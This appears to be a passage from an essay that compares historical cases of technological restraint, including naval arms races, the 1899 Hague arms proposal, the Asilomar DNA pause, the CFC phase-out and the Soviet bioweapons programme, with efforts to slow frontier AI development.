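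Waiting had disadvantages for Britain. The French emperor, Napoleon III, hoped his new fleet would pressure Britain into supporting his plans for Europe, and according to Lambert, Britain's relative weakness at sea limited its policy on Italy in 1859. Britain then kept taxes fairly high and spent much of the extra money on fortifying its dockyards. In an 1861 debate, according to UK Parliament's record, the MP William Lindsay complained that each navy was growing because the other was. He quoted a French writer who asked who would halt first, "if not the stronger". France gave up first. In December 1861 Napoleon III's government surrendered its power to raise extra money without consulting the legislature, and France took until 1865 to 1867 to finish the ironclads it had ordered in 1860.

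British restraint probably did little to delay the ironclad. French armoured gun platforms fought successfully in October 1855, and France ordered the *Gloire*, a seagoing ironclad, less than three years later. A more ambitious Britain might have built one in that time, but designers in both countries still had to work out how to make an armoured ship seaworthy.

### Britain builds *Dreadnought* first

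Half a century later the navy did the opposite. HMS *Dreadnought* entered service in December 1906. It had ten 12-inch guns, when a typical battleship had four, and could steam continuously at almost 21 knots. 1914-1918-online's *Dreadnought, HMS* (2016) reports that British leaders knew the American, Italian and Japanese navies were planning similar ships. Sir John Fisher, the navy's professional head, wanted to build one first. His ship made every other battleship obsolete, including Britain's.

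Fisher stockpiled material for *Dreadnought* before the design was final and delayed other ships to finish this one, according to The National Interest's *The First Real Battleship*. Work began in October 1905, five months after Japan had started the *Satsuma*, and took about 14 months. The US Navy didn't complete its first comparable ships until early 1910. If no other country would have finished one sooner than the US, *Dreadnought* brought the new type of battleship forward by about three years.

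Other navies soon followed. By August 1914 the European powers, the United States and Japan had built 92 dreadnought battleships and battlecruisers (a faster, more lightly armoured type), at £2 million to £3 million each. Britain had 29 and Germany 17. According to the Churchill Archives Centre, the naval estimates put forward in 1908 surprised the British cabinet. Critics accused Fisher of throwing away Britain's large lead in older battleships. But other countries were about to make those ships obsolete anyway, so he gave up a few more years of that lead in return for a head start with the new ships.

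Fisher may not have wanted a battleship race. In *HMS Dreadnought (1906)*, Ross describes two explanations for Fisher's reforms. The historian Arthur Marder thought they were meant to contain Germany, while Jon Sumida later argued that Britain had to get more out of a limited budget. Ross thinks Fisher expected submarines and fast cruisers to replace battleships. The plans for 1905 included four of these cruisers and only one battleship. Other navies copied the battleship, which shows that the leader in a technology can't choose which part of it rivals will take up.

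Britain also faced more competition in 1905 than in 1858, when it had one serious rival. At least three other navies were now planning the same advance, so waiting would have preserved the old fleet's value for less time. In Gan's model of the AI race, too, companies with more competitors are less willing to wait.

### Russia asks everyone to stop

In August 1898 Russia's foreign minister, Count Mikhail Muravyov, handed foreign diplomats a note proposing a conference on limiting armaments. He complained that countries were spending hundreds of millions on weapons that the next discovery would make worthless. Russian officials were also worried that Germany and France were adopting field guns that fired much faster than Russia's, and they expected Austria-Hungary to do the same. Russia was already paying for new rifles and warships. Its war minister, Aleksei Kuropatkin, had suggested a ten-year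 agreement in which neither Russia nor Austria-Hungary would buy the new guns, and his colleagues had widened this into an appeal to all the powers.

A freeze would have spared Russia the cost of catching up, so other governments had reason to doubt its motives. Tsar Nicholas II had also approved 90 million roubles for extra warships earlier that year, which gave them further reason for doubt.

At a conference of 26 countries in The Hague in 1899, Russia proposed that no country should increase its peacetime army or military budget for five years, or its naval spending for three. The German delegate, Colonel Gross von Schwarzhoff, replied that the number of soldiers was a poor measure of an army's strength, which also depended on things like railways, fortresses and length of service. Under the Russian plan, a country could still have grown stronger by building railways towards its border.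 A limit on AI would have a similar gap if it covered only the computing power used in training, because developers could still improve their algorithms.

The delegates agreed only that limits on military spending were highly desirable. Russia adopted its own quick-firing field gun in 1900 and a better one in 1902, so the proposal didn't even delay the weapon that had prompted it. Fisher, who attended as Britain's naval delegate, started work on the battleship *Dreadnought* six years after the conference.

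The countries did accept some narrower bans. They promised not to drop explosives from balloons for five years, when nobody could do it effectively. By 1907, when they discussed renewing the promise, airships had improved, and several powers, including France and Germany, refused to sign. The countries also renounced shells designed only to spread poison gas. In 1915 Germany released gas from cylinders, which the wording didn't cover, and both sides were soon firing gas shells.

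### Biologists pause their own experiments

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some of them worried that bacteria carrying dangerous genes might escape and infect people. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten other prominent researchers asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments. These included giving bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and inserting DNA from viruses that cause cancer in animals.

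About 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and recommended resuming most of the work with precautions that matched the risk, such as sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside them. They still ruled out the most dangerous experiments. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, issued detailed guidelines in June 1976. The original pause lasted about seven months, and the official rules came almost two years after it began.

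As far as anyone knows, researchers everywhere complied. The pause was fairly easy to keep because few laboratories could do the experiments, the people asking for it were among the leaders in the field, and a meeting to decide what happened next was only months away. Scientists also worked mainly for credit, which they could get only by publishing, so anyone who broke the pause would have had to keep the results secret or admit what they had done. By contrast, an AI company can profit from a model it keeps secret.

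Commercial competition began quickly. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic gene-splicing method in November 1974, and the biotechnology company Genentech started in April 1976. In early 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco was racing a Harvard team to copy the rat gene for insulin. The San Francisco researchers used a piece of bacterial DNA that the NIH hadn't yet certified as safe. They destroyed the results, repeated the work with approved material and still announced success first.

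The guidelines also affected competitors unequally. In 1978, the Harvard team had to take its experiment with the human insulin gene to a high-security laboratory in England, where the experiment failed. Genentech and its partners assembled the gene chemically, which let them avoid the strictest precautions. They were first to produce human insulin this way, and it went on sale in 1982.

By then the NIH had relaxed its rules several times, as experience suggested that most of the work was much less dangerous than feared. The pause probably delayed some experiments by months without putting any laboratory behind its rivals, because they all stopped together. Scientists were eager to continue, and they ended the pause once they had precautions that most of them considered adequate. But most of the people who judged the precautions stood to benefit from restarting, and they left biological weapons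 and the genetic alteration of people off the agenda at Asilomar.

### DuPont changes sides

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, stable chemicals that manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. DuPont, the largest producer, made about a quarter of the world's supply. It promised to stop making them if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health, but for years it argued that the evidence was too weak to justify strict limits.

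In September 1986 DuPont backed an international limit on CFC production. A year later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which committed industrial countries to halving their production and use of CFCs by the end of the century. Three senators then reminded DuPont's chairman, Richard Heckert, that the company had promised to stop production if the evidence justified it. He replied on 4 March 1988 that it didn't yet. Eleven days later, a panel of scientists organised by NASA reported that the ozone layer had already thinned over populated parts of the northern hemisphere. On 24 March DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

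In their 1997 article *There's Money in the Air*, James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argue that DuPont saw a chance to profit from substitutes for CFCs. The company had looked for substitutes in the 1970s but cut back its research around 1980, because they would have cost several times as much as CFCs and few customers would have paid for them. A legal limit on CFCs would make them scarce, and customers would then need the substitutes even at the higher price.

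However, DuPont had no substitute ready to sell in large quantities in 1986 and said that developing one would take about five years. In a history of the ozone negotiations, Edward Parson rejects the popular story that the company had made a breakthrough. DuPont had another reason to want a treaty, because an international limit would also bind its European competitors. The United States had banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, while European companies kept supplying theirs, and by 1986 a lawsuit was pushing the American government towards further rules.

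Substitutes therefore help explain why DuPont could accept a common limit in 1986, but not so easily why it reversed its position in March 1988. If the company had been planning to profit from a rapid end to CFCs, its chairman would have had little reason to refuse one three weeks earlier. The new evidence, and the damage to DuPont's reputation if it broke its promise, explain the timing better. CFCs also accounted for only about 2% of DuPont's sales, so keeping the promise didn't threaten the company's survival.

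Rivals had little choice but to follow, because the Montreal Protocol restricted trade with countries that stayed out. From 1990, richer countries also helped poorer ones pay for the change. Industrial countries ended nearly all production of CFCs by 1996, and refrigeration continued with other chemicals. Scientists could detect cheating by measuring the air. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the authorities there took action.

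### Reactors that cost too much and an airliner few wanted

American electricity companies ordered about 40 nuclear reactors in 1973 and more than two dozen in 1974, but only a handful a year from 1975. None of the reactors they ordered between 1974 and 2007 produced electricity. Opponents fought projects in court and regulators demanded design changes, especially after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. High interest rates made delays very expensive. The Shoreham plant on Long Island, which its owner estimated in 1966 would cost less than $100 million, eventually cost about $6 billion and never opened commercially, partly because local officials wouldn't approve an evacuation plan.

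Public fear explains only part of this. Companies had already cancelled dozens of reactors before Three Mile Island because demand for electricity was growing much more slowly than they had expected. Demand doubles in about ten years at 7% a year, the rate before 1973, but takes more than 23 years at 3%, so companies that had ordered reactors for the faster rate no longer needed all of them.

Liability slowed nuclear power less than it might have, because Congress limited what the industry would have to pay for an accident. Private insurers would cover only $60 million of damage per reactor, so in 1957 Congress promised another $500 million of public money and capped the industry's liability at the total. Manufacturers had said they wouldn't build reactors without such protection. If AI developers had to insure themselves fully against a catastrophe, the cost might slow them more than many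 safety rules would, so it's worth watching for liability caps in AI bills.

Other countries didn't stop when the United States did. France responded to the oil crisis of 1973 by building more than 50 reactors, which supplied about three-quarters of its electricity by 1990. In 1977 President Jimmy Carter indefinitely postponed the commercial reprocessing of used reactor fuel, which separates out plutonium that a country could use in weapons. He hoped other countries would do the same, but France, Britain and Japan went ahead with reprocessing.

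In March 1971 the US Senate voted 51 to 46 to stop funding Boeing's planned supersonic airliner. The government was paying for most of the development, so the vote ended the project. Opponents objected to the cost, the noise and possible harm to the atmosphere. In 1964 the government had tested sonic booms over Oklahoma City for six months, and about a quarter of the residents said they could never learn to live with them.

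Supporters of the American supersonic airliner warned that cancelling it would give the market to Concorde, which Britain and France were developing together, and the Soviet Tu-144. Both aircraft had already flown, so the American withdrawal didn't delay supersonic travel. The market turned out to be very small. Airlines had taken options on more than 70 Concordes, but only British Airways and Air France bought any, 14 in total, and the Tu-144 carried passengers for just seven months. In 1973 the United States banned civilian supersonic flights over its territory, which made Concorde even less attractive to airlines. That ban probably held back supersonic travel more than the cancellation did.

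### A secret weapons programme

President Richard Nixon ended the American programme to develop biological weapons in November 1969. The United States gave up little, because its military leaders doubted the weapons were useful and it already had nuclear weapons. In 1972 it joined Britain, the Soviet Union and many other countries in signing a treaty that banned developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons. The treaty took effect in 1975 but didn't provide for inspections.

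The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme instead of ending it. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, many in an organisation that officially worked on medicines and vaccines. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas report in their 2012 history that Soviet officials widely assumed the Americans were cheating too. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some American scientists found the explanation plausible. Western governments learned much more when a senior Soviet scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the truth in 1992.

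The treaty may still have discouraged other countries, and it gave Britain and the United States grounds to press Moscow once they had evidence. But it took 17 years, and evidence from an accident and a defector, to establish what the Soviet Union, one of the treaty's main sponsors, was doing. The Soviet programme was hard to find because legitimate biology uses much of the same equipment and knowledge. An AI agreement would have the same problem with any data centre that both served customers and trained models, and a few months of undetected work could be enough to take the lead.

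### Which cases end up on the list?

People who think restraint is practical often point to long lists of examples. Grace names about ten fields in which she thinks concern about safety or ethics has greatly slowed research or use, including nuclear energy, geoengineering, human cloning and many kinds of medical research. American regulators, for example, banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection kills about 500,000 people a year. Grace says she is guessing at the economic value of the technologies on her list.

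Maas's *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) finds a surprising number of cases in which people delayed, abandoned or never built strategically promising technologies that many had thought inevitable. Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases but says many need much more analysis.

These lists show that restraint is possible, but not how often it works when demand is strong. Suppose people try to restrain 1,000 technologies, and succeed with 30% of the 900 that have weak demand and 5% of the 100 that have strong demand. A complete list of successes would contain 275 technologies, only five of them with strong demand. The list would look encouraging even though restraint failed for 95 of the 100 technologies with strong demand.

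It can also be hard to tell restraint from lack of interest. Electric cars nearly disappeared in the early twentieth century, when their batteries were heavy and stored little energy, though some of the decline might be due to buyers who thought petrol engines were more masculine. A case like this counts as restraint only if the technology would have spread sooner without the objection.

Grace gives penicillin as an example. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, although infections were killing hundreds of thousands of Americans a year. She takes this as evidence that economic forces are weaker than people think, so small obstacles can cause long delays. That seems right, but it also means that a long gap between a discovery and its use isn't evidence that anyone chose to wait.

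Selection can also hide successes. If a government quietly refused to fund a project in 1950 and nobody revived it, historians may never have heard of it. A better test would start with every serious attempt to restrain a valuable technology, including the failures, and record how much demand there was before anyone knew the outcome. It would include dreadnoughts and Russia's field-gun proposal as well as recombinant DNA.

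Grace answers the objection about weak demand by arguing that an AI that would probably destroy its makers would be worse than useless to them, and nobody needs a treaty to stop people building a machine that is useless to its owner. But this deters developers only if they believe it before they build the AI. Those who see revenue now and a disputed chance of disaster later will treat the technology as valuable.

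### How AI differs

The table compares frontier AI with five of the earlier cases.

| Technology | What going ahead offered | Who could go ahead | How others could find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ironclads, 1858 | A temporary military advantage | Britain and France | Visits to dockyards |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Scientific credit, with products years away | A small number of laboratories | Published research |
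| Supersonic airliners, 1971 | Prestige and probable losses | Three national or joint projects | Public test flights |
| Biological weapons, after 1972 | Uncertain military value | Many governments | Accidents and defectors |
| CFCs, 1987 | Low costs, until substitutes were ready | A limited number of chemical producers | Measurements of the atmosphere |
| Frontier AI, 2026 | Revenue, national power and faster research | A few companies, with others months behind | Released models and some outside evaluators |

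**Commercial value.** CFCs made up only about 2% of DuPont's sales, while OpenAI and Anthropic earn nearly all their revenue from AI models and need it to pay for chips they have already ordered. They could stop improving their models and still sell the existing ones, which DuPont couldn't do with CFCs, but customers would leave if a competitor kept improving. DuPont also had substitutes for CFCs, whereas AI companies have no other product that would serve the same customers without the danger. A rule for all AI companies would most resemble the Montreal Protocol if it restricted dangerous models but let companies keep selling safe ones.

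**The number of developers** makes AI look easier to restrain than biological weapons, since few companies can afford to train a frontier model. Few companies made CFCs either, which helped governments agree to restrict them. But AI companies just behind the frontier can replace those that stop, and some of them publish their models' weights. Once thousands of people have downloaded a model, a government can't recall it the way it can close a chemical factory to comply with a treaty.

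Britain had about two years' warning of the French ironclad *Gloire*. A British officer, Lieutenant Colonel Claremont, visited the Toulon dockyard during the ship's construction and watched the French fire at armour plates, as Breemer describes. A large AI data centre is just as hard to hide, but a rival government would have to negotiate access to learn what its chips were computing.

**Self-acceleration** is the difference with the least precedent. The *Gloire* couldn't help anyone design a better ship, so Britain's shipyards were as productive after a year's delay as before it. If a country starts 12 months behind and works at one and a half times its rival's speed, it gains half a month every month and catches up in two years. But if the new technology makes the rival's own research 50% faster, both move at the same speed and the follower stays 12 months behind. If it doubles the rival's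 speed instead, the gap widens.

Recombinant DNA came somewhat closer to AI in this respect, because biologists used it to study genes and develop further techniques. But they still had to design and run the experiments themselves, which limited how quickly a laboratory could pull ahead. AI agents already do part of this work for AI developers. A company that planned to follow a rival and then overtake it, as the Royal Navy did, would have to do so before the rival's agents gave the rival a lasting advantage in speed. Copying would help, as it helped DeepSeek, but only with advances the rival had released or failed to keep secret.
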